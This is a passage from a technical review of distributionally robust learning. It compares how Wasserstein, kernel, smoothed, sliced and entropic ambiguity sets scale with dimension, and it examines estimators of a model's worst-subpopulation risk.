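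The choice $s=2$ did better than values near 1. A separate test with one covariate used $\alpha$ at 15 percent for training and the worst 5 percent for evaluation. Only the version with the higher moment still gave reasonable results; a version with smooth weights alone did not. The limit of $\alpha^2$ would explain this, because training at 15 percent with $s=2$ covers groups down to 2.25 percent.

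I would not conclude from these simulations that dimension hardly matters. The label depends on only one covariate, so the conditional risk of a good model is nearly constant in the other 49 directions. The simulations also used 1,000 held-out examples with 100 labels each to choose $L/b$. That is 100,000 labels for one setting, far more than the few hundred or thousand used for training, and repeated labels make the conditional risk easy to estimate.

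The experiments on real data compare methods rather than convergence rates. One used 1,989 individual ratings to predict how similar people find two words. Ordinary training did little better than chance on the worst 5 percent of word pairs. Joint training cut that error by nearly half, and marginal training cut it further. Another experiment trained on red wines and tested on white ones. Marginal training still had the lowest worst-case loss, although this is not a subpopulation shift.

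The third dataset concerns reoffending. The population was split in two in seven different ways, such as by sex or age, and each error rate is for the worse-off half of a split. Ordinary training had error rates of about 38 to 45 percent. Joint training with $s=2$ raised them by 4 to 11 percentage points. Marginal training with the smallest $L$ lowered them by 1 to 3 points on six splits and raised them slightly on the seventh, with margins of error of around one point. Training with such a small $L$ is close to ordinary training, so the method helped most here when it changed the usual objective only a little.

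### How much of the slowness is unavoidable

Duchi and colleagues do not prove a lower bound, but a short argument shows that some dependence on dimension is unavoidable if we assume only that the conditional risk has bounded slope. The argument needs only two models and $\alpha=\tfrac12$.

Suppose the covariates are uniform on the unit cube, which is divided into $n^2$ cells with sides of length $n^{-2/d}$. The risky model has a loss of 0 or 1, depending on the label. In one possible world, its conditional risk is ½ everywhere. In the other, the conditional risk starts at ½ and either rises or falls with a slope of 1 towards the centre of each cell, depending on a coin flip for that cell. The worst half of the population then consists of the cells where it rises, and the average risk there exceeds ½ by a fixed fraction of the side length. The cautious model has the same loss for everyone,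 halfway between the risky model's worst-case risks in the two worlds.

With $n$ examples and $n^2$ cells, there is about a 60 percent chance that no two examples share a cell. In that case, the risky model's losses look like independent fair coin flips in both worlds, and no procedure can determine which world produced them. Every procedure therefore picks the wrong model with probability at least 30 percent in at least one of the worlds. The excess worst-case risk is then at least a constant times $n^{-2/d}$.

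In ten dimensions this is $n^{-1/5}$, so halving the error takes at least 32 times as much data, compared with 2,048 times in the upper bound. In 50 dimensions it takes at least 34 million times as much. Halving the error when choosing between two models by their ordinary risk would take only four times as much data in any dimension. So the adversary causes slow convergence here, unlike in the cases with Wasserstein balls. In those cases, one can compute the penalized loss of each example directly, but here the adversary responds to an average that nobody observes.

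The argument also applies to estimating the worst-case risk of the risky model alone. The fast rate Li and colleagues prove for evaluation therefore needs stronger conditions than a bounded slope.

Published lower bounds for related problems do not close the remaining gap. *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (2022) considers a majority and a minority group that may overlap only partly. Without overlap, the excess risk can't shrink faster than n^(−1/3), where n is the number of minority examples, even with unlimited majority data. *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives upper and lower bounds for learning a smooth function on one population from data that come partly from another. Both papers study learners that estimate a function without a fixed list of parameters, which is slow even if no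 adversary chooses the population.

*Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (Mandal, 2026) does claim a fast rate for training when only the covariates shift. It studies rules for deciding who should receive a treatment. The method estimates each person's benefit with a debiased score, which is a predicted benefit plus a weighted version of the prediction error on that person's actual outcome. With this correction, the errors of two fitted models, one for outcomes and one for the probability of treatment, enter the estimate as a product. If each error shrinks at only $n^{-1/4}$, the product is of order $n^{-1/2}$. The paper states an overall rate of $n^{-1/2}$, up to logarithms, for several ambiguity sets, including the one based on conditional value at risk.

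I would treat this rate with caution. Mandal defines the problem with an adversary that reweights covariates, but in the algorithm the adversary gives each person's score a separate weight. The score includes the noise in that person's outcome, so the algorithm appears to solve the joint problem instead of the marginal one. The two-worlds argument also seems to apply to a randomized trial with known treatment probabilities, and it would rule out a general rate of $n^{-1/2}$ in more than four dimensions. Mandal cites a matching lower bound of order $n^{-1/2}$, but it concerns shifts in the outcomes of people with given covariates.

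## Other distances and added structure that speed up training

A Wasserstein ball needs a radius of order $n^{-1/d}$ to contain the true distribution because the distance compares averages of every function with slope at most 1. A distance that compares fewer functions puts the sample closer to its source, so a smaller radius is enough. For a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions, such a distance has the form

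$$d_{\mathcal F}(P,Q)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[f]-\mathbb{E}_P[f]\big\}.$$

*Statistical optimal transport* makes a similar point about hypothesis tests. A test based on the Wasserstein distance is designed to detect every departure from, say, a normal distribution, but has little power against any of them. A test that only compares means can detect a shifted mean with few samples, but cannot distinguish a standard normal variable from a coin flip worth +1 or −1.

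No choice of distance improves the guarantee for every loss of bounded slope. By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein formula, some loss with slope at most 1 has a risk under $P$ that exceeds its sample average by $W_1(P_n,P)$. Its worst-case risk over any ambiguity set that contains $P$ exceeds that average by at least as much. For 10,000 examples from the ten-dimensional unit cube, the excess is at least 0.33. Another distance can help only with losses in the smaller class or close to it.

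### Kernel balls

A kernel $k(x,y)$ scores the similarity of two points. The Gaussian kernel, for example, is $\exp(-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ is its width. Weighted sums of the functions $k(x,\cdot)$, and their limits, form a space $\mathcal{H}$ with a norm that is larger for rougher functions. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares averages of the functions with norm at most 1. It has a simple formula,

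$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}\,k(X,X')+\mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X,Y),$$

where $X,X'$ are independent draws from $P$ and $Y,Y'$ from $Q$.

If $k(x,x)\le1$, each example corresponds to a vector of length at most 1 in $\mathcal{H}$. The MMD between the sample and the distribution it was drawn from is the distance between the average of $n$ such vectors and its expectation. This distance is at most $n^{-1/2}$ on average, whatever the dimension of the data. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Generalization in Kernel Methods* (Staib and Jegelka, 2019) uses a bound of this kind to set the radius, which is 0.045 for 10,000 examples and 95 percent confidence.

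They also show that if the loss belongs to $\mathcal{H}$, its worst-case risk over the ball is at most its average on the sample plus $\varepsilon\|\ell\|_{\mathcal H}$. This bound can still depend on the dimension through the norm. The next table shows the norm in ten dimensions for a hump-shaped loss $\exp(-\|z\|^2/2s^2)$, which never exceeds 1, with a Gaussian kernel of width 1.

| Width $s$ of the hump | Norm | Penalty at radius 0.045 |
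|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.045 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 0.45 |
| 0.72 | 144 | 6.4 |
| 0.70 | infinite | infinite |

The squared error of a model in $\mathcal{H}$ can lie outside $\mathcal{H}$. For example, squaring a Gaussian of width 1 gives a Gaussian of width 0.707, whose norm in $\mathcal{H}$ is infinite. Staib and Jegelka handle this for Gaussian kernels by measuring the squared error with a kernel of width $\sigma/\sqrt2$ instead of $\sigma$.

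Zhu, Jitkrittum, Diehl and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel Distributionally Robust Optimization*, derive a dual problem that searches over functions in $\mathcal{H}$. If a function $g$ in $\mathcal{H}$ lies above the loss everywhere, the worst-case risk is at most the sample average of $g$ plus a penalty $\varepsilon\|g\|_{\mathcal H}$. This helps when the loss is a hump narrower than 1, because $g$ can be a hump of the same height and width 1. The penalty is then only 0.045, although the sample average of $g$ is higher than that of the loss.

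In a ball defined by a bounded kernel, moving an example very far uses hardly more of the radius than moving it a few kernel widths. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) notes that replacing a share $a$ of the population with any other distribution moves it by at most $2a$ in MMD, if $k(x,x)\le1$. At a radius of 0.045, the adversary can therefore send 2.2 percent of the mass anywhere. If the loss and the data space are both unbounded, the worst-case risk is infinite at every positive radius. By contrast, a Wasserstein ball of order 1 and radius $\varepsilon$ would add only $\varepsilon L$ to the risk for a loss with Lipschitz constant $L$.

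### Smoothing and slicing

The smoothed Wasserstein distance adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to both distributions before comparing them. This is the same as comparing averages of Lipschitz functions blurred by the noise. *Smooth $p$-Wasserstein Distance* (2021) reports a rate of $n^{-1/2}$ at order 1 in any dimension for data with tails as light as a normal distribution's.

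Cosso, Martini and Perelli (2025) show in *Mean convergence rates for Gaussian-smoothed Wasserstein distances and classical Wasserstein distances* that this rate holds at order 1 for heavier-tailed data if the data have a finite moment of order greater than $d+2$, or greater than 12 in ten dimensions. Their results for higher orders bound the $p$-th power of the distance, so a rate of $n^{-1/2}$ at order 2 means $n^{-1/4}$ for the distance itself. They also give an example with all moments finite where the rate cannot be substantially better.

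Smoothing makes the distance very small for some attacks that can still raise the loss substantially. Suppose the examples all start at the same point, and the adversary splits each one in two and moves the halves by 0.1 in opposite directions. The ordinary distance is 0.1, but with $\sigma=1$ the smoothed distance is only about 0.004, because the noise hides most of the change. A loss with a sharp dip at the original point can still rise by the full 0.1. At equal radii, the smoothed ball is therefore larger than the ordinary one, and it offers less protection only if the user shrinks it to take advantage of the faster rate.

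A smaller $\sigma$ keeps the smoothed distance closer to the ordinary one. Cosso and colleagues bound the difference by a multiple of $\sigma$, which is $6.2\sigma$ at order 1 in ten dimensions. With $\sigma=0.01$, the two distances differ by at most 0.062, but the smoothed distance from 10,000 examples to the uniform distribution on the cube is still at least 0.27. Combining the same inequality with the covering bound for every $n$ shows that the constant in front of $n^{-1/2}$ must be at least 2,000. *Statistical optimal transport* says that this constant must grow exponentially with $d$.

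The sliced Wasserstein distance instead projects both distributions onto a line, computes the one-dimensional distance, and averages over all directions. On a bounded space, the sliced distance between a sample of $n$ examples and the distribution it came from shrinks at $n^{-1/2}$, because the distance along each line does. Each one-dimensional distance can be computed by sorting the projected points. However, a shift in one direction nearly disappears in the projections onto most other directions when the dimension is high. Moving every example by one unit along a single coordinate gives a sliced distance of 0.26 in ten dimensions and 0.08 in a hundred.

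### Reweighting whole examples

Ambiguity sets based on f-divergences around the sample allow inputs and labels to shift together, but only by reweighting the observed examples. The worst-case risk of a fixed model then depends only on the distribution of its loss, a single number per example. If the loss lies between 0 and $M$ and no example's weight can grow by more than a factor of $1/\alpha$, the error in estimating this risk is of order $M/(\alpha\sqrt n)$ in any dimension.

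The chi-squared divergence, which uses $\phi(t)=(t-1)^2$, shows how small such a set can be. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the worst-case risk at a divergence of at most $r$ is at most

$$\text{average loss}+\sqrt r\times\text{standard deviation of the loss on the sample},$$

with equality as long as the best weights are not negative. Setting $r=1.645^2/n$ adds 1.645 standard errors. For one model fixed in advance, this is approximately a 95 percent upper bound on the ordinary risk. Staib and Jegelka count it as a drawback that such sets typically exclude $P$, but, as with small Wasserstein balls, the bound can hold anyway.

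The cost is that the adversary cannot introduce new cases and may simply pick out examples with noisy labels.

### Entropy-regularized transport

Entropic regularization changes the cost of a transport plan $\pi$. At order 2, the cost becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\|z-z'\|^2+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_0),$$

where $\pi_0$ is a reference plan and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. The minimum cost over plans is the Sinkhorn discrepancy. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Control Based on Sinkhorn Ambiguity Sets* (2025) defines it with general reference distributions. A common choice of $\pi_0$ moves each example by Gaussian noise.

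The adversary then has to spread out each example's mass, because sending it all to a single point incurs an infinite penalty. Sending it all into a region that the noise reaches with probability $r$ incurs a penalty of at least $\tau\log(1/r)$. Halving the width of a small target region divides $r$ by about $2^d$. In ten dimensions, this adds about $6.9\tau$ to the minimum penalty, which discourages precise attacks.

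*Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) describes its method as less conservative than the Wasserstein version and leaves statistical guarantees to future work. *Sinkhorn Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Control* (2026) proves that Sinkhorn ambiguity sets are convex and weakly compact, and that its reformulation recovers the known Wasserstein results as the regularization goes to zero.

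In 2023, Azizian and colleagues gave a guarantee for the regularized problem with a radius of order $n^{-1/2}$. Unlike their result without regularization, it does not require the gradient of the loss to stay away from zero. But it bounds the risk after the reference noise is added to the data, not the true risk. If all the data are at zero and the loss is a hump of width 1 centred there, the true risk is 1. With a noise level of 0.1, the risk after adding noise is 0.95 in ten dimensions and 0.007 in a thousand. For a convex loss, adding the noise cannot lower the risk, so the guarantee also bounds the true risk.

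Azizian and colleagues point out that regularized transport distances between a sample and its source avoid the curse of dimensionality, but this does not directly give a guarantee for the robust problem. Robust training needs a reference plan fixed in advance, which introduces a bias.

### The same shift under different distances

Suppose we draw 10,000 examples uniformly from the ten-dimensional unit cube, then move every example by 0.3 along the first coordinate. The table compares the size of this shift with the typical distance between a sample and the distribution it was drawn from.

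| Distance | Sample to source | Size of the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein, order 1 | at least 0.33 | 0.30 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel of width 1 | about 0.007 | about 0.19 |
| Sliced Wasserstein, order 1 | about 0.004 | 0.08 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | infinite | infinite |

A Wasserstein ball large enough to contain $P$ also contains the shifted sample. A kernel ball with Staib and Jegelka's radius of 0.045 contains $P$ with 95 percent confidence but excludes the shifted sample. A sliced ball sized to cover sampling error also excludes it. A Kullback–Leibler ball excludes it at every radius, because the shift moves the examples to new points.

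The comparison depends on how one sets the radius. At the same numerical radius, the kernel ball in this example would contain the whole Wasserstein ball, because a function with norm at most 1 in this $\mathcal{H}$ also has slope at most 1. The Wasserstein ball protects against the shift only because sampling error forces its radius to be so large.

A user worried about this shift could increase the kernel radius to about 0.23, which covers both the shift and the sampling error, but the adversary can then move 11 percent of the mass to any location. With a Wasserstein ball of fixed radius, moving mass further always uses more of the radius, and the worst-case risk already converges at $n^{-1/2}$ for model classes of moderate size. Changing the distance therefore helps little unless the user needs a ball that contains $P$.

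Few papers compare these distances directly on the same task. In simulations by Duchi and colleagues, a kernel version of their method degraded less with dimension but performed worse overall. *Distributionally Robust Set Representation Learning Under Inference-Time Element Corruption* (2026) implements Wasserstein, Kullback–Leibler and MMD versions of robust learning for models whose inputs are sets with some corrupted elements. All three versions build on the paper's own method of synthesizing data, so a difference in their accuracy would not be due only to the distances' convergence rates.

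### Losses that depend on a few directions

Structure in the problem can avoid the slow rate without changing the ball. In *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions*, Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2024) consider losses that depend on the data only through $k$ weighted sums of the coordinates. For example, the loss of a neural network whose first layer has three outputs has $k = 3$. The sums may differ between models, and the loss can depend on them in very complicated ways.

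One way to measure the distance between the sample and $P$ is to take the largest Wasserstein distance between their projections onto the same $k$-dimensional subspace. If this distance is at most $\tau$, the risk of each model in the class under $P$ is at most its worst-case risk over an ordinary Wasserstein ball of radius $\tau$ around the sample, even if $P$ is outside the ball.

The proof extends the earlier argument for linear models from one direction to $k$. By moving the examples only along the $k$ directions a model uses, at a transport cost of at most $\tau$, the adversary can give their projection onto those directions the same distribution as under $P$, so the model's risk also equals its risk under $P$.

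If the covariance of the data is bounded, $\tau$ shrinks like $n^{-1/k}$ when $k > 2$ and like $n^{-1/2}$ when $k$ is 1 or 2, up to logarithms and factors that depend on $d$ and $k$. With 100 coordinates ($d = 100$) and three directions ($k = 3$), halving $\tau$ takes roughly eight times as much data instead of $2^{100}$ times. The trained model's ordinary risk is at most $2L\tau$ above the lowest in the class, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the best model's loss.

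Nietert and colleagues state that their earlier 2023 analysis kept a term of order $n^{-1/d}$ even when $k$ was a small constant. That term therefore came from the method of proof. They also cite a lower bound of order $n^{-1/k}$ for estimating all the projections at once, so the dependence on $k$ is unavoidable for that task. This bound does not rule out a faster rate for a smaller class of models, such as one with a fixed number of bounded parameters.

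The ball still covers ordinary Wasserstein shifts if the user adds the size of those shifts to the radius. However, the user can only choose among models that use at most $k$ directions. Nietert and colleagues leave open whether a tractable method could depend only on the number of directions in the best model's loss when other models in the class use more.

Independence between parts of the data can help too. *Structured ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2023) introduces "Wasserstein hyperrectangles", which limit the shift in each component of the data separately. These sets shrink faster than a Wasserstein ball at the same confidence level, and they avoid the curse of dimensionality if the components have few enough dimensions.

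A calculation for the ten-dimensional cube shows how large the gain can be. If all ten coordinates are independent, we can estimate each one's distribution separately and multiply the estimates together. With 10,000 examples, each estimate is off by about 0.003 in Wasserstein distance, so the combined one is off by at most about 0.03 on average, compared with at least 0.33 for the empirical distribution. The covering bound does not prevent this because the combined estimate sits on $10^{40}$ points. If the coordinates are in fact dependent, though, the estimate converges to the wrong distribution. (Data near a low-dimensional surface need no such assumption, because the empirical distribution adapts automatically.)

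### Corrupted training data

If the sample is corrupted, the Wasserstein ball may be centred on the wrong distribution. An adversary who moves 1 percent of the examples 1,000 units away can shift the empirical distribution by 10 in Wasserstein distance. A radius large enough to cover this shift would make worst-case training useless for most purposes.

Nietert and colleagues study an adversary who changes a share $a$ of the examples arbitrarily and the rest by an average of at most $\rho$. Their algorithm finds the directions in which the sample's variance is implausibly large, randomly removes examples that lie far out in those directions, and repeats until the excess variance is small. If the clean data have a variance of at most 1 in every direction, and the sample is large enough relative to $d$ and $1/a$, the result is within a constant times

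$$\sqrt{ka}+\rho+\text{sampling error}$$

of $P$ in every $k$-dimensional projection, with probability at least 2/3. With 1 percent corruption, the first term is 0.1 for one direction and 1 for a hundred. More data does not reduce the first two terms, and no estimator can improve on them by more than a constant factor over this family of distributions.

One can then train on a Wasserstein ball around the filtered sample, with this error as its radius. The excess-risk bound of $2L\tau$ still applies, so the corruption limits how small the bound can get, while the sampling term keeps its faster rate in $k$.

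The published algorithm is efficient in theory, but its constants are not meant for practical use. It stops filtering once the excess variance falls below $10^{10}$ times the corrupted share, plus a term for the smaller changes. With 1 percent corruption, it would not filter the data unless the excess variance were at least 100 million.

Xu and colleagues criticize this approach for assuming that the clean data have about the same variance in every direction. The main theorem of Nietert and colleagues needs only an upper bound on the variance, although a sharper result for data without the smaller changes needs the stronger assumption. The method of Xu and colleagues doesn't use a known variance bound, but finding its best subset of examples exactly is NP-hard. Two of their three algorithms approximate the Wasserstein distance with an entropic version, and the third uses a sliced version.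 The simplest of the three algorithms scores each example by the effect of removing it alone, which works for isolated outliers but fails when the outliers form a cluster.

A kernel ball requires less data cleaning, because corrupting 1 percent of the sample moves the empirical distribution by at most 0.02 in MMD, however far the corrupted examples move. With 10,000 examples, increasing Staib and Jegelka's radius from 0.045 to 0.065 would cover this corruption. For an unbounded loss on an unbounded space, the worst-case risk would still be infinite.

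## Evaluating one finished model over every large subpopulation

Li and colleagues estimate a finished model's average loss on the worst subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction α of the population, and they contrast their convergence rates with the $n^{-1/d}$ rates for training.

Some of the difficulty remains even without a search over models. An evaluator can compute each example's penalized loss for a Wasserstein ball, but first has to learn its conditional risk from the attributes that define the subpopulations. The dimension $d$ is now the number of these attributes.

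### Predicting losses from attributes

The user chooses the attributes $z$, which need not be the model's inputs. If $\mu(z)$ is the conditional risk, the worst-case risk $W_\alpha$ is the average of $\mu(z)$ over the fraction $\alpha$ of the population where it is highest. Adding attributes can raise $W_\alpha$ but never lower it, because a coarser description averages high and low risks together. If the attributes include the whole example, including its label, $W_\alpha$ becomes the joint worst case.

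The procedure of Li and colleagues uses $n$ test examples that played no part in training the model:

1. Split the test examples into $K$ equal folds and set one fold aside.
2. On the other folds, fit a regression $\hat\mu$ that predicts each example's loss from its attributes. Any machine learning method will do.
3. Find the cut-off that these predictions exceed for a share α of the examples. This step needs only attributes, so unlabelled data can help.
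4. On the fold set aside, average the predictions over the worst share α and add a correction for the regression's errors.
5. Repeat with each fold set aside in turn, and average the $K$ results.

Without the split, the regression could memorize noise. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10 percent of every kind of case, so that $W_\alpha$ is 0.1 for every α. A regression that reproduces each test example's loss would select exactly the misclassified examples, and the estimate at α = 10 percent would be 1. On a fold the regression has not seen, the examples it selects are misclassified about as often as any others, and the corrected estimate is about 0.1.

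### What the correction does

The earlier model has a loss of 2 on 5 percent of people and 0.1 on the rest. Many regression methods pull their predictions towards the average to reduce noise. If the regression pulls them a fifth of the way, it predicts a loss of 1.64 for the small group and 0.12 for everyone else. With α at 5 percent, the average over the worst 5 percent of predictions is 1.64, although the true value is 2.

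The correction is

$$\frac1m\sum_{i}\hat\tau(z_i)\,\big(\ell_i-\hat\mu(z_i)\big),$$

where $m$ is the size of the fold and $\hat\tau$ is $1/\alpha$ above the cut-off and 0 below it. It measures how far the actual losses in the selected group exceed the predictions. Here they exceed them by 0.36 on average, which brings the estimate back to 2. Statisticians call this step debiasing.

When the cut-off selects exactly a share α of the fold, the predictions cancel and the estimate is the average observed loss of the selected group. The regression then only determines who is in the group, so it can be wrong about the level of the losses as long as it ranks people correctly. The correction can't fix a bad ranking. For example, if the regression selects only half of the small group and the rest of the 5 percent are other people, the estimate is 1.05.

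The selected group is a real subpopulation with a share of about α, so its risk cannot exceed that of the worst such subpopulation. The corrected estimate is therefore never too high, apart from sampling noise and small errors in the cut-off. The training criterion of Duchi and colleagues, by contrast, is rarely too low. Underestimating the risk is the more dangerous error for someone who has to certify a model.

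Fortunately the error shrinks quickly as the regression improves. Someone is wrongly left out only if their true conditional risk is close to the cut-off, and then whoever takes their place has nearly the same risk. If no prediction is off by more than $e$, and the conditional risk has density $f$ near the cut-off, a short calculation shows that misranking lowers the estimate by at most about

$$\frac{f\,e^2}{\alpha}.$$

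With $f=1$, α = 10 percent and $e=0.01$, this is 0.001, whereas the uncorrected estimate can be off by the full 0.01.

### A dispute over debiasing

At about the same time, *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) proposed a similar estimator. Its framework also covers narrower shifts, such as clinicians changing how often they order a test while the mix of patients stays the same. In that case, the cut-off is a function of the patient's characteristics instead of a single number, and the evaluator has to learn that function too.

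When the whole distribution of the attributes may shift, their estimate averages

$$\hat\eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbf 1\{\hat\mu(z)\ge\hat\eta\}\,(\ell-\hat\eta)$$

over the fold set aside, where $\hat\eta$ is the cut-off from the other folds. Li and colleagues object that this treats the cut-off as a second estimated quantity, so the estimator must also be protected against errors in $\hat\eta$. They say that the proof of this protection is incorrect and that the estimator "does not appear debiased". In particular, the proof cites Danskin's theorem, which gives the derivative of an optimized quantity, although the expression contains no optimization.

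Even without that proof, we can check that small errors in the cut-off or in $\hat\mu$ have no first-order effect on the estimator, provided that the conditional risk has a bounded density at the cut-off. Raising the cut-off by a small amount $\delta$ adds $\delta$ to the first term and subtracts $\delta/\alpha$ times the share of people above the cut-off from the second. At the correct cut-off that share is $\alpha$, so the two changes cancel. Some people also drop out of the group, but their conditional risk equals the cut-off, so they contribute nothing to first order. The same is true of a small change in $\hat\mu$, which only moves people at the cut-off.

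So the objection seems right about the proof, but the estimator still seems sound. In their appendix, Subbaswamy and colleagues differentiate the indicator as if it moved gradually between its old and new values, when it actually jumps. The resulting term still averages to zero at the true values, and the conclusion still holds.

The two estimators are also nearly the same. Given the same regression and cut-off, they differ only because Li and colleagues choose $\eta$ again on the held-out fold when they average the predictions. Their estimate is therefore never higher. The gap is about $f/(2\alpha)$ times the squared error of the cut-off as a quantile of the predictions, which is typically of order $1/n$. Both theorems assume a regression error below order $n^{-1/3}$, so the dispute has little bearing on the role of dimension.

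### Three guarantees

The strongest result of Li and colleagues is a central limit theorem. As $n$ grows, $\sqrt n$ times the error of the estimate approaches a normal distribution with mean zero. The evaluator can estimate the variance of this distribution from the data and report an ordinary confidence interval. Part of the variance comes from noise in the losses of the selected group, and it is the same as when averaging $\alpha n$ losses. With 10,000 examples, $\alpha$ = 5 percent and a standard deviation of 1 within the group, this noise contributes a standard error of 0.045.

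The theorem has three main conditions. The losses must have bounded variance given the attributes. The conditional risk, and functions between it and the fitted regression, must have a positive and bounded density at the cut-off. Most importantly, the regression's largest error anywhere in the attribute space and the error of the cut-off must both shrink faster than $n^{-1/3}$.

A second guarantee holds at every sample size, for losses between 0 and $M$. It doesn't assume that the regression class contains the true conditional risk. Let $\bar\mu$ be the best function in the class. On each fold, with high probability, the error is at most

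$$\frac{CM}{\alpha}\Big(\sqrt{r_n}+\sqrt{\frac{K\log(2/\delta)}{n}}\Big)+\frac2\alpha\,\|\bar\mu-\mu\|_2 .$$

Here $C$ is an unspecified constant, $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the root mean square over the population, and $r_n$ measures how rich the class is. For a class of VC dimension $v$, a standard measure of flexibility, $r_n$ is of order $v\log(n/v)/n$. With $v=20$, $\alpha=10$ percent and a constant of 1, the complexity term is 1.1 times the largest possible loss with 10,000 examples and 0.15 times that loss with a million.

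This bound is proportional to the regression error rather than its square. The proof bounds the correction and the average of the predictions separately, so the bound doesn't reflect any benefit from debiasing. If $r_n$ shrinks slowly because the class is rich, the bound shrinks equally slowly.

Li and colleagues call their third guarantee "dimension-free". It replaces the complexity of the class with the regression's performance on the fold set aside:

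$$\frac2\alpha\Big(\sqrt{\text{excess error}}+\|\bar\mu-\mu\|_2+CM\Big(\frac{2K\log(2/\delta)}{n}\Big)^{1/4}\Big).$$

The excess error is the regression's mean squared error on that fold minus the error of $\bar\mu$, or zero if the difference is negative. The bound is intended for deep networks, which have enormous complexity but often predict well on new data.

The last term shrinks only as $n^{-1/4}$. With 10,000 examples, five folds, α = 10 percent, 95 percent confidence and a constant of 1, it is about five times the largest possible loss. Reducing it to a tenth of the largest possible loss would take about 77 billion examples.

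The other two terms depend on functions that the evaluator doesn't know. Li and colleagues suggest bounding the excess error from above with the lowest error that any function in the class can achieve on the fold. But a large network can often fit every loss in the fold exactly, which makes that lowest error zero. The bound on the excess then becomes the regression's whole error, including noise that no regression could predict. For a classifier that errs on 10 percent of every kind of case, this noise has a standard deviation of 0.3. At α = 10 percent, it contributes 6 to the bound, although the loss can never exceed 1. The third guarantee therefore explains why a good predictor helps, but it doesn't give a usable confidence limit for very flexible networks.

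### Where the dimension goes

The condition on the regression error hides the role of $d$. By a standard result, if all that is known about the conditional risk is that it has β bounded derivatives, the best guaranteed rate for its largest estimation error is

$$n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$$

up to logarithms. This beats $n^{-1/3}$ only if $3\beta>2\beta+d$, or in other words if β exceeds $d$. The following table gives the exponent β/(2β + d), which has to exceed 0.333.

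| Bounded derivatives | 2 attributes | 10 attributes | 50 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.33 |

The theorem's conditions imply that, with ten attributes, the conditional risk must have more than ten derivatives. Li and colleagues do not state this result themselves, but they do say that their evaluation error depends on the dimension through the error in estimating the conditional risk.

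The requirement may be stricter than necessary. By the earlier calculation, misranking lowers the estimate by an amount of order $e^2$, which is negligible compared with $n^{-1/2}$ if $e$ shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$. β would then need to exceed only $d/2$, which means more than five derivatives for ten attributes.

The comparison with training also mixes different assumptions. The training guarantee of Duchi and colleagues assumes only that the conditional risk has a bounded slope, which corresponds to one derivative. Under that assumption the central limit theorem never applies, even with a single attribute, because the regression rate is then only $n^{-1/3}$. The next table compares the rates for ten attributes when the slope is bounded, ignoring logarithms.

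| Quantity | Rate | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical term in the training guarantee, $s=2$ | $n^{-1/11}$ | 2,048 times as much |
| Largest error of the loss regression | $n^{-1/12}$ | 4,096 times |
| Bound on the debiased estimate's error | $n^{-1/6}$ | 64 times |
| Lower bound for any estimate of $W_\alpha$ | $n^{-2/5}$ | 5.7 times |

The last two rows assume a bounded density at the cut-off. Without it, misranking can cause an error proportional to $e$ instead of $e^2$, and the debiased estimate may converge as slowly as the regression.

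The lower bound adapts the earlier two-worlds argument. In one world, the conditional risk rises steadily across the population. In the other, a coin flip adds a small bump or dip to this risk in each of $n^2$ cells, with a height proportional to the cell's side length, $n^{-2/d}$. As before, the losses often look the same in both worlds. The bumps and dips cancel far from the cut-off, but near it they change who belongs to the worst group, which raises $W_\alpha$ by order $n^{-4/d}$. With 50 attributes, halving the error takes at least 5,800 times as much data, whatever the method.

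So evaluation has an advantage, but its convergence rate still depends on dimension unless the conditional risk is very smooth or has some simpler structure. If the risk is a sum of functions of one attribute each, and every function has two bounded derivatives, standard methods estimate it at the rate $n^{-2/5}$ for any fixed number of attributes, which is fast enough. But a sum can't represent interactions between attributes, so it can't describe a model that fails only on older women but does well on older men and younger women. Li and colleagues developed their method largely to find such intersections.

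They also give a bound for linear regressions with many independent attributes when the sum of the absolute coefficients is bounded. When the sample size $n$ is small relative to the square of the number of attributes, the bound is roughly of order $n^{-1/4}$ and depends only logarithmically on the number of attributes.

If the attributes take only a few values, averaging the losses for each combination of values gives an error of order $n^{-1/2}$. The conditional risk then has no density at the cut-off, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. Subbaswamy and colleagues handle this by adding a little random noise to the predictions. This introduces a bias, which the user can make as small as desired.

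The theorem concerns a regression's largest error, but evaluators often check only its average error. They trust a flexible regression because it predicts losses well on held-out data. Such a regression can still underestimate the losses of a rare, high-loss group. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that regularization can cause this underestimation when α is small, unless the dataset is large.

The simulation by Li and colleagues doesn't test the effect of dimension. They draw five independent normal inputs and give each example a label according to a fixed linear rule, which they reverse whenever the first input is above 1.645. This affects 5 percent of the population. They then evaluate a fixed linear classifier at α = 30 percent, with the first input as the only attribute. Gradient-boosted trees predict the losses, and the number of examples doubles repeatedly from 1,000 to 256,000, with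 40 runs at each size. The estimates approach the true value of about 0.647. But the plotted estimates leave out the correction, so they don't show what debiasing adds, and one attribute is the easiest case for the regression. (Their applications to medical and satellite data use many more attributes.)

### The smallest subpopulation that is still safe

Users can sometimes name an acceptable loss more easily than a subpopulation share. For such cases, Li and colleagues report the smallest share $\alpha^*$ at which $W_\alpha$ is still acceptable, and call it a certificate of robustness. Every subpopulation with a share above $\alpha^*$ has an acceptable average loss, so a smaller $\alpha^*$ is better.

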